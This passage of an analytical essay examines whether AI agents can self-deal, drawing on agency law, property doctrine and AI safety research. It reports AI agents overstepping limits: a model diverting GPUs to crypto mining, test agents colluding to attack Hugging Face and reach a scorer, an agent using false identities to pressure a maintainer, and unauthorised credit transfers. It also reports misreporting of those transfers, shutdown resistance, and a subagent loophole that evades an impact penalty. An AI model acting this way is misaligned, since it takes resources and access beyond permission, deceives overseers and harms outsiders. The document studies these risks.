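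Rules that prevent an act work whether or not the agent fears punishment. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* treats agency law as a specification of harms to avoid, and considers how to avoid them through software design instead of incentives and penalties. One way is to control APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to one another. If the API for a firm's payment system doesn't accept requests for administrator rights, an AI agent can't get those rights through it, whatever its goal, and the firm doesn't need to know whether the agent would have misused them.

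Courts can also apply the conflict and profit rules without proof of a bad motive, which is even more useful for AI agents than for people. The directors in *Regal* had to pay although nobody proved them dishonest. That can seem harsh, because a court could have questioned them and judged their honesty. An AI agent's answers to such questions may be worth very little as evidence. Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes out is not a faithful record of how it reached its answer, so its explanation can be plausible but have little to do with its actual decision.

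That research also weakens rules about disclosure. Kolt describes a possible duty for AI agents to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest. He also suggests presuming that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. Human agents can usually make such disclosures because they know who is paying them and which friends they would like to help, but an AI agent may lack the equivalent information about itself.

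Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The agent did not understand the difference between the file and the session text, so its statement wasn't deliberately deceptive. A firm that uses such an agent needs its own record of what the agent did, because the agent's honest account could be wrong.

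### The company behind the agent

The rules that fail for AI agents can still work for the companies that build and operate them. In Riedl and Desai's example of a shopper who pays $450 for an item available at $425, the company that runs the AI agent has a deal with the seller. That company has money and a reputation to lose, and a court could make it hand over its profit. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists referral fees and partnership payments among the gains that a disloyal provider might have to return. On this view, the company has the important conflict of interest, and the software acts on it.

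Riedl and Desai distinguish loyalty from alignment because an AI agent could understand exactly what the shopper wants and still choose the offer that suits the company.

Cheong and colleagues report evidence that models will do this. In 2026, Wu and others tested 23 language models on commercial recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. They even promoted payday loans when instructed to in system prompts (standing instructions from whoever operates the model). The study can't show how often real companies give such instructions.

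*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon as its main example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an AI agent that buys products from other websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 it combined this with other features to create "Alexa for Shopping". According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, users don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations favour Amazon's profits or its advertisers. They object that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers towards bad purchases and that a shopper would have no way of knowing, though they haven't shown that the agent does this.

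They propose that developers and deployers, not the software itself, should owe users a duty of loyalty when their AI agents act for consumers, starting with fields such as health care and finance. A company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and it could not steer users towards its partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. It would need users' informed consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, and their explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

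Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges would create this duty, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. Congress or a regulator would have to act. They also don't think private lawsuits would be enough to enforce it. A shopper who overpays by $25 will probably never find out, and few people would sue over that amount even if they knew.

Even where a duty exists, companies may be able to reduce it through their terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that courts generally allow this if the principal consents, and users of large platforms routinely consent without real bargaining power.

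In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, that would rule out such waivers for AI agents that people use on large online platforms. His office announced on 21 July that he was introducing the bill (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it became S. 5051 and is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, but Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a discussion draft in August.

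The June draft forbids a "custodial user agent" to manage a user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It defines a custodial user agent as software so, read literally, the clause forbids something only if software can benefit. The drafters may have meant the company that provides the agent, but they define the provider separately and could have named it here. A user who runs her own AI agent also counts as its provider under the draft, and in her case there may be no company for the clause to cover.

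The clause is also narrower than the profit rule in *Regal*, because it applies only if the user suffers. But whether or not anyone benefits, the draft also prohibits the AI agent from acting in a way that will cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or that is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance and is responsible for any pattern of violations. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an AI agent acts without authority.

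Some company instructions override a user without being disloyal in a way the law should forbid. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent with undivided loyalty to its user would have to ignore its provider's safety limits, and could become what other authors call an "AI henchman". A company that stops its AI agent from helping a user commit fraud overrides the user's wishes, but this is very different from taking a commission from a seller.

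In the invented case, an AI agent reserves $20,000 of computing and becomes the only way for a firm to pay its suppliers. A conflict of interest between the agent's provider and the firm could explain much of this. If the provider also sells the computing, the reservation looks like ordinary self-dealing. The payment arrangement would also help the provider by making it hard for the firm to cancel its subscription.

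But suppose the firm runs free software on its own computers, and nobody outside the firm profits from anything the AI agent does. A flaw in the agent's training could still lead it to collect administrator rights it doesn't need. No company's interest would explain this, and a duty on companies to avoid conflicts of interest would not prevent it. The firm still couldn't trust the agent's judgement about how much access the agent should have.

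## Does it matter that an AI agent cannot own what it acquires?

When judges order a disloyal fiduciary to hand over a profit, they take something that has become part of his wealth. The four directors in *Regal* each had about £1,400 in profit that they could have spent, saved or left to their children. An AI agent never has any money of its own, which may be the best reason to think it can't enrich itself.

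### One estate instead of two

Self-dealing normally moves value from one person's estate, meaning everything they own, to another's. If Ben sells himself Ana's car for $5,000 less than it is worth, her estate shrinks and his grows by $5,000. An AI agent has no estate for value to move into. Suppose it diverts $1,000 of its firm's money into a new account. If the account is in the firm's name, the firm still owns the money. If the account belongs to the agent's provider or a stranger, the account holder is $1,000 richer and the firm can sue them. The agent owns nothing in either case, so a court that ordered it to repay the $1,000 would have nothing to collect.

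The firm may also find it easier to get things back. If Ana thinks Ben cheated her, she can't just take money from his bank account. She has to sue him and prove it. But a firm that dislikes its AI agent's purchases can cancel them or close the accounts without having to prove that the agent was disloyal, because the purchases and accounts already belong to the firm.

If self-benefit means gaining legal ownership, this objection defeats the second step of the argument, at least while the law prevents AI systems from owning things.

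### What US states have decided

Ownership normally requires legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have it, but AI systems don't, and several US states have passed laws to prevent them from gaining it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) identifies Idaho's 2022 statute as the first such law. Under its current text (Counsel Stack, *Personhood Status*), artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment "shall not be granted personhood".

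The Utah Legislature followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, sued in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the statute is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

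Two other states changed only their general definition of a "person". North Dakota excluded AI from it in 2023, though Liebman notes that this doesn't prohibit the state from granting AI personhood. Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

Bills in other states have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it does not seem to have become law. In June, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law about schools as one of the state's only AI regulations. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the House bill, hoped to bring some of his ideas back. A Missouri bill died when the session ended in May, according to the legislative tracker Ungovr.

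Ohio's House Bill 469 deals most directly with property. It would bar AI systems from being an "owner, controller, or title holder" of any kind of property and from serving as a company's director or manager (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill has had three committee hearings, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists no vote on it. Thad Claggett, the bill's sponsor and the committee's chair, said in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the AI bills before him was ready for a vote. Lawmakers have until mid-December to act.

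The sponsors of these bills were mostly worried that companies would blame their AI systems for harm. Maynard thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) he gave the example of a self-driving car company that blames its software for a crash. California has addressed the same worry without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself there by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously.

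Even a complete ban on AI ownership would not settle who owns what an AI agent acquires. Ohio's bill would attribute it to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation", and these could be three different companies. In the invented case, one company might have trained the model and another might run it as a service for the firm. The contracts and the names on the accounts would normally settle who owned the $20,000 of computing, but an AI agent that opens accounts in several names could make ownership hard for lawyers to establish.

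Legislators could also give AI agents the right to own property. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, legal persons are whatever the law gives rights or duties to, and they already include corporations, ships and municipalities. If Congress made AI agents legal persons and gave the invented agent title to the computing it reserved, the agent could sue anyone who interfered with the reservation, which would be a real gain in security. But it could run no more software on those machines than before. Most of what the computing does for the agent comes from being able to use it.

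### Owning, holding and controlling

Title is the legal right to a thing. Possession is having it in one's keeping, and practical control is the ability to decide what happens to it. When Ana leaves her car with a parking attendant, she keeps title and he takes possession. A thief who drives it away has possession and control but no title. A systems administrator may never have seen the company's servers, which sit in someone else's building, but he can decide what runs on them.

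English criminal law once had trouble with the difference between owning and holding. In *R v Bazeley* (1799), a bank clerk pocketed a £100 note from a customer's deposit. Theft then meant taking something out of another person's possession. The judges decided that the bank had never possessed the note, because it had gone straight from the customer to the clerk, and they let him go. Parliament quickly passed a statute against embezzlement to cover such cases.

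In the invented case, the firm's money is a debt its bank owes it, so nobody possesses the money the way Bazeley possessed the note. The firm has the legal right to the money, but the AI agent decides in practice which supplier gets paid, because all payments go through it. Under Ohio's bill, an AI system could not be a "controller" of property. That could stop anyone from claiming legal rights on the agent's behalf, but it would not remove the agent's access to the account.

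### The Roman slave's fund

Under Roman law, a slave could not own anything, and whatever he acquired belonged to his master. Many masters nevertheless set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to manage. It might contain cash, a workshop or a ship, and even other slaves. Roman slaves were human beings whom the law treated as property, so the comparison with AI agents is only about how the *peculium* worked legally.

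Anyone who traded with the slave could sue the master, but normally only for up to the value of the fund, plus any benefit the master received from the deal. Suppose a firm's AI agent has $30,000 left in its budget and signs a $70,000 contract that brings the firm no benefit. Under a rule like this, the supplier could recover at most $30,000. But a master who had appointed the slave to run a business could be liable for the whole debt.

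The master could also grant free administration of the fund, which resembles general authority. Free administration did not include a power to make gifts. The jurist Ulpian, writing about sons who held similar funds under their fathers' legal power, explained that a father does not grant free administration so that his son can squander the property. Ulpian's reason was the risk of loss, which is also the main reason NCCUSL gave for requiring an express grant. He did not mention any gain to the son.

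Some slaves used the fund to buy their freedom. The master already owned this money in law, so he could have taken it and kept the slave. But masters often honoured these bargains, since the hope of freedom gave slaves a reason to work hard and manage well. By the second century, emperors had given some protection to a slave who arranged for a third party to buy and free him with his own savings.

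Like Unocal's directors, these slaves gained from property they didn't own. But this doesn't show that an AI agent gains from its budget, because a slave was a person who wanted to be free, and the money mattered to him mainly for that reason.

Modern writers revived the *peculium* for a different purpose. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, proposed a "digital peculium" for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). A robot that trades for its owner would be backed by a fund of known size, so its trading partners would know how much they could recover if something went wrong, and the owner would know that one bad contract wouldn't ruin him. A firm that adopted Pagallo's scheme would limit what it owed outsiders for a robot's mistakes. But the scheme would do nothing about an AI agent that had made itself hard to remove, and the firm would still lose money from the missed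 payments and lost sales.

According to the jurist Paul, a slave's fund stopped being a *peculium* as soon as the master no longer wished it to be one. The master might have to chase an uncooperative slave to get the cash back, but he could usually rely on force. A modern firm that changes its mind about an AI agent's budget depends on its systems to carry out the change, and may have no comparable way to enforce it.

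### Money that belongs to whoever has the key

Cryptocurrency makes the gap between legal title and control much wider. A person spends bitcoin by signing a transaction with a private key, a very long secret number. The computers that maintain the currency check that the signature is valid, but not who made it or whether the signer had a right to the money.

James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, says that a hard drive with the key to about 8,000 bitcoins went to a rubbish tip in Newport in 2013. The council would not let him dig for it, and in January 2025 a High Court judge dismissed his claim against the council. Howells may well legally own the bitcoins, which are worth enough to make him extremely rich, but he cannot spend them without the key.

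Suppose a firm lets its AI agent create a bitcoin wallet for paying overseas suppliers, and the agent stores the only copy of the key where no employee can read it. The firm owns the coins. If a human bookkeeper had the only key, a judge could order her to reveal it and send her to prison if she refused. No judge can pressure software that way. The firm could still search the agent's files, or order the provider to do so, but if that failed it would be in the same position as Howells.

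The firm can also lose its title to a digital asset when someone else gains control of it. Under Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that many US states have adopted, a buyer who pays for a digital asset in good faith and gains control of it can take it free of earlier ownership claims. If the agent spends the firm's coins on something the firm never wanted, the firm may no longer have a claim to them. Article 12 defines control as something a "person" has, so the AI agent has no control in this legal sense, even though it signs every transaction.

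A firm can avoid most of this by requiring more than one key. In a common arrangement, any two of three keys are enough to make a payment. If the AI agent holds one key and two managers hold the others, the agent can propose a payment but can't make it alone, and the managers can move the money without the agent. The firm has the same title to the money in both arrangements, but the extra keys give it the ability to use what it owns.

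### A company without members

An AI agent might also get close to ownership through a company, since companies are legal persons. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained how in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible kind of US business whose owners are called members and whose internal rules are set out in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has a few steps:

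1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She puts money or other property into the company.
4. She resigns, leaving a company that has property but no members.

The company would own the property, and no human would have the right to overrule the software. Under a model statute that several states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change.

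Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes and that judges would be unlikely to accept the result. Legislators who wrote rules for small businesses probably didn't mean to let software run a company on its own. There are practical obstacles too, since an LLC needs someone to receive legal documents, and banks want to identify the people behind an account. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He worried that criminals could use such companies and that a company facing a ban in one place could move to another with laxer rules.

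Most of the new personhood laws don't clearly prevent this. North Dakota's definitions, as Counsel Stack publishes them, count an LLC as a person but not AI, so a company run by software would apparently still be a person there. Linda Halsey, in an article Liebman mentions, wants Idaho to repeal its ban because she thinks it conflicts with the legal status of corporations that operate through AI. Ohio's bill comes closer to preventing this, since it would void any attempt to appoint an AI system as a manager.

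If Bayern is right, the objection that an AI agent has no estate is much weaker. The agent still wouldn't own anything, but a company that must always follow its decisions would in effect own property on its behalf. However, a human would first have to give up the property. In the invented case, the firm has not given up its property, and a subsidiary that the agent set up in the firm's name would belong to the firm.

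### Formal and real authority

A firm can keep every legal right over its AI agent and still make few of the decisions. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and tends to go to whoever has the relevant information.

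In their model, a principal and an agent are choosing a project. Some projects are disastrous, so if neither has investigated, they do nothing. If the principal has investigated, she picks the project that is best for her. If only the agent has investigated, he recommends the one he likes best, and she accepts because it is usually good enough for her and she has nothing better to go on.

Let E be the chance that the principal is informed and e the chance that the agent is. The agent then has real authority with probability

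> (1 − E) × e

Suppose the best marketing project is worth $100,000 to a firm and the one its AI agent prefers is worth $60,000. The managers have time to look into one decision in five, and the agent is informed 90% of the time. The agent makes the decision in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the managers have the right to overrule it in all of them. The firm expects 0.2 × $100,000 + 0.72 × $60,000 = $63,200 from each decision.

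If the managers looked into half of the decisions, the agent's share would fall to 45% and the firm would expect $77,000. The extra work would be worth doing if it cost less than $13,800 per decision. A central point of Aghion and Tirole's paper is that a human employee whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to look for good projects. If his chance of being informed fell from 90% to 60%, the firm would expect only $68,000, and most of the benefit of closer supervision would disappear. An AI agent may not lose motivation in this way, in which case firms can supervise it more closely than they would a person.

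Aghion and Tirole list a principal's overload among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. In their model, a principal may even choose to be overloaded, because employees who expect less interference show more initiative. AI agents could easily overload a manager without anyone choosing it, since one agent can produce more proposals in an afternoon than a manager can read in a week.

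In the model, managers can take back real authority over any decision by doing the work of informing themselves. The AI agent's position in the invented case is more durable, because even better-informed managers can't pay suppliers without the agent.

### What it would cost to replace the agent

One measure of this kind of leverage is what it would cost the firm to replace the agent. Buying the computing didn't make the firm richer, since it exchanged $20,000 in cash for $20,000 of prepaid service. But suppose the campaigns go well, and after six months the firm's total assets have grown by $20,000, while the cost of replacing the agent has risen from $2,000 to $60,000.

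| Cost of replacing the agent | First day | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and setting up a new agent | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Recovering administrator rights and reconnecting suppliers | $0 | $18,000 |
| Rebuilding the work of the ten subordinate agents | $0 | $12,000 |
| Late payments and lost sales during the change | $0 | $25,000 |
| Total | $2,000 | $60,000 |

The firm's accounts would show the $20,000 but not the $58,000. Accountants record a liability when a firm is already obliged to pay, and the firm is not obliged to replace its AI agent. A careful auditor might mention the dependence as a risk, but the balance sheet would stay the same. An owner who read only the accounts would conclude that the agent had done well for the firm and taken nothing for itself.

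The $60,000 is roughly the largest loss from the agent's bad behaviour that the firm would rationally tolerate. On the first day, the firm would replace an agent that was going to lose it $3,000, but after six months it would save money by keeping one that was going to lose it $50,000. A human manager who was that expensive to replace could ask for a raise, as managers do when they choose investments that only they can run. The AI agent may not want a raise, but it has much more freedom to pursue sales in ways the firm dislikes.

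The arrangement may still be worthwhile. If the firm puts the chance of needing to replace the agent at 10%, the expected extra cost is $5,800, well below the $20,000 gain. The firm would expect to lose money only if it put the chance above about 34%. It might also get the gain without most of the dependence. If a second administrator account and a written record of the suppliers' details would have cost $500, the firm seems to have gained little by going without them.

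Replacement cost is an imperfect measure of leverage, though. Some of it reflects ordinary merit, since a firm that replaces an excellent salesman with an average one loses sales even if he did nothing underhanded to gain leverage. It can also be high when no agent is involved. Moving a company off an old database can cost millions, but nobody thinks the database has benefited, because it isn't trying to do anything. Replacement cost indicates leverage only if the system has an aim that could differ from the firm's.

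### Penalising an agent for what it could do

Some AI researchers have tried to build the concern about control into an agent's goals, without considering ownership at all. Alexander Turner, who also led the work on the formula for power, proposed one method with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They add a penalty to the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals:

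> R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve if it took action a first, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is how much it could achieve if it did nothing for one step. Σ adds up over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the second sum puts the penalty on a standard scale, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty counts.

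Suppose the AI agent needs to pay an invoice, and its designers have chosen three auxiliary goals: running advertisements, testing prices and moving money between accounts. If the agent does nothing, it could score 10 on each, or 30 in total. It can ask for permission to pay approved invoices, or it can take full administrator rights, which would be slightly more useful for the task.

| | Limited permission | Full administrator rights |
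|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| What it could then score on the three goals | 11, 10, 12 | 11, 10, 19 |
| Total change | 3 | 10 |
| Penalty, if λ is 6 | 6 × 3/30 = 0.6 | 6 × 10/30 = 2.0 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0.6 | −0.5 |

With the penalty, the agent asks for the limited permission instead of taking full administrator rights. The firm owns the accounts in either case, and its ownership doesn't affect the calculation. The designers also don't have to decide whether the agent would have benefited from full rights.

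Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in very small grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, an ordinary agent disabled its off switch to reach its goal, while an agent with the penalty left the switch alone. The method worked even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die and a careless player can wreck them. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

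Both experiments are several years old and used simple agents in games. The calculation is much harder for an office agent built on a language model, because someone would have to estimate what it could achieve after every possible action. The result also depends on the choice of λ and the auxiliary goals, which nobody knows how to make well. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. If the auxiliary goal has nothing to do with payments, the penalty might not count the administrator rights. Because the formula penalises losses of ability as well as gains, it could also discourage an agent from giving up access that it no longer needs.

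In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found a loophole that is a particular problem in the invented case. The formula counts only what the agent itself could do. Suppose the agent starts a subordinate agent with full administrator rights and instructs it to use them only to increase sales and to refuse any other request, even from the first agent. The first agent is no more able to move money between accounts than before, so its penalty for the arrangement could be close to zero. But software pursuing the first agent's goal would now control the firm's payments, and the firm would have ten such subordinates to check.

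## What have AI agents acquired in practice, and to what end?

Developers and investigators have described several real cases in which AI agents acquired computing resources, access or influence that nobody had asked them to. The agents owned none of it, so these cases can't show that agents gained ownership, but they are better evidence about leverage and what agents use it for.

An AI agent might collect extra resources for its assigned task, as when the agent in the invented case buys computing power to raise the firm's sales. It might collect them to raise the score people use to grade its work, which can go up even if the work gets no better. Or it might collect them to keep itself running. An agent that protected its own operation for its own sake would come closest to ordinary self-interest.

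### Computing diverted to mining

ROME is a language model that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write and run code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred, and their timing matched episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. From the logs, the team found that the model had started the activity itself.

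Among other things, ROME diverted some of the team's GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a currency's network in return for new coins. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither activity was in the task instructions or necessary for the tasks.

ROME never owned the processors, which the team had set aside for training. The mining was clearly against the team's interest, because it used up computing time, raised their costs and exposed them to legal trouble. A human employee who mined coins on her employer's machines would presumably do it to keep the coins. But in describing the incident, the team does not say who would have received any coins or quote any reasoning from the model about what they were for.

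The team calls such events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The phrase suggests that mining was a means to something, but the team doesn't identify what. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this kind of behaviour. However, the model may have repeated a pattern from text about misused servers, which often mentions mining, or it may have tried many commands during training and happened to try these. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether mining ever improved the model's reward and whether the model did anything to obtain the coins.

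### Access sought for a better score

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can attack a program through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

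Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents obtained control over some of Hugging Face's computers, as well as credentials and copies of private records belonging to Hugging Face or other outsiders.

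The agents also acquired influence over one another. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. When the investigators traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that originated with the coordinator, though it had no formal authority over any of them. By pooling their work, the agents reached results that the investigators think even a very long-lived agent would probably not have reached alone.

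To find out what the agents wanted, the investigators had AI tools read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
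| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, the automated system that would decide whether an agent had passed. For about 30%, it was to get solutions or records. The investigators caution that they didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

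The agents were so interested in the scorer because many of them had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. The agents could produce the right answer by other means, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. They hoped that Hugging Face's records would reveal how the scorer worked.

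OpenAI was running the test to learn what its models could do, and a false pass would have defeated that purpose. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness. Their reasoning shows that they often knew they were going beyond the task, but most continued. At least one refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. The agents that continued resemble the sales agent that favours recorded sales over lasting ones, except that their pursuit of the measure harmed an outside company as well as their principal.

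There is little sign that these agents valued their own survival. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, or end their run, because the results might help others. One hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but other agents urged it on, and it decided that its prospects were already so poor that the sacrifice was rational. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment when it judged that the information wasn't worth the danger to its task. Both decisions make sense if an agent values staying in operation mainly as a way to pass.

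They also show that "the agent's own score" describes the goal too narrowly. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help them, and the investigators found little evidence of agents that took from the board without contributing. One researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. Some agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions from a principal. An agent that attacks a company because a coordinator assigned it the job is following the wrong instructions, and may not expect any gain.

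### False identities in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered a smaller incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a security challenge in a simulated network 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

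These figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 went wrong. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

In the most serious sequence, an agent created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent was trying to acquire influence over a person's decision, which nobody can own the way they own a computer.

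AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. The accounts it left behind fit this explanation, because they were for other agents working on the same challenge. Similarly, an employee who leaves her keys for a successor gains nothing from them, though she may care whether the job gets done.

Several features of the test made this behaviour more likely. In some runs, AISI misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, but hadn't told them to use it only for that, or told them not to manipulate people. It had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with safety training.

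AISI plainly didn't want its software to deceive strangers, so the agent set aside AISI's interest even while pursuing the challenge it was given. AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent knew the strangers were real. If the agent thought it was manipulating characters in an exercise, its behavior is weaker evidence of how it would treat a firm's suppliers.

### What happens when the approved route fails

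It is hard to tell from these incidents which goal an agent was pursuing, because nobody reran the same situation with one thing changed. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this with seven simulated office tasks in *Instrumental Choices*. Each task had an approved way to finish and a shortcut, and several shortcuts involved acquiring something. For example, an agent could take computing credits from another team, use an account with a higher quota than its own, or interfere with the controls that were about to shut down a machine it was using.

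They tested ten models on all seven tasks under eight conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 trials. The agents took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. How often agents took the shortcut varied widely by condition. Each condition had 210 trials, and the counts below are derived from the differences the researchers report.

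| Condition | Trials with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, stakes critical | 4 |
| The same, with wording that suggested survival was at stake | 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

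The last two rows, in which the agents had permission to take the shortcut, are the most relevant to self-benefit. The agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. A human embezzler wants money whether or not it helps her employer's project. If these agents had a general desire for money, access or computing power, it should have appeared in the last row, although seven short tasks may have offered little that would serve a hidden aim.

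Blocking the approved route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37, while dramatic wording had almost no effect. The researchers checked the 86 cases individually and found clear evidence in 83 that the agent took the shortcut to get the task done. In 78 of those 83, the agent connected the shortcut to the task in its messages, and in 74 it had tried the approved route first.

In one task, a fictional firm's cloud service was about to slow down because its team had run short of credits. When the approved route was blocked, a model called GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team without the finance department's permission, remarking that the department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. The firm still owned the credits after GLM-5.1's transfer, but it did not get to decide which team should have them.

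This looks more like an overzealous employee raiding another department's budget to meet a deadline than like greed. Some agents also gave misleading accounts of what they had done, which would be serious in an employee. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't think such statements establish deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

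Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and three of the tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the approved route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to four. The samples are tiny, but an agent with a strong private motive would have had less reason to respond to these measures.

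### Do AI agents try to keep themselves running?

An agent that resists shutdown seems self-interested. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish studied this behavior in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models (*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026). They gave each model a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the rate of interference in such tests reached 97%, even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

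A team at Google DeepMind doubted that this resistance to shutdown had anything to do with survival. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same Palisade Research setting. The model seemed to treat the task as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. It stopped resisting when the team told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority.

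Ambiguity can produce the same conflict in people. Suppose an employer tells a clerk to finish a report tonight and to leave when the caretaker closes the building. If the caretaker arrives when the clerk has one page left, she might lock the door for ten minutes to finish it. She would be disobeying one instruction to carry out the other, not defending her job.
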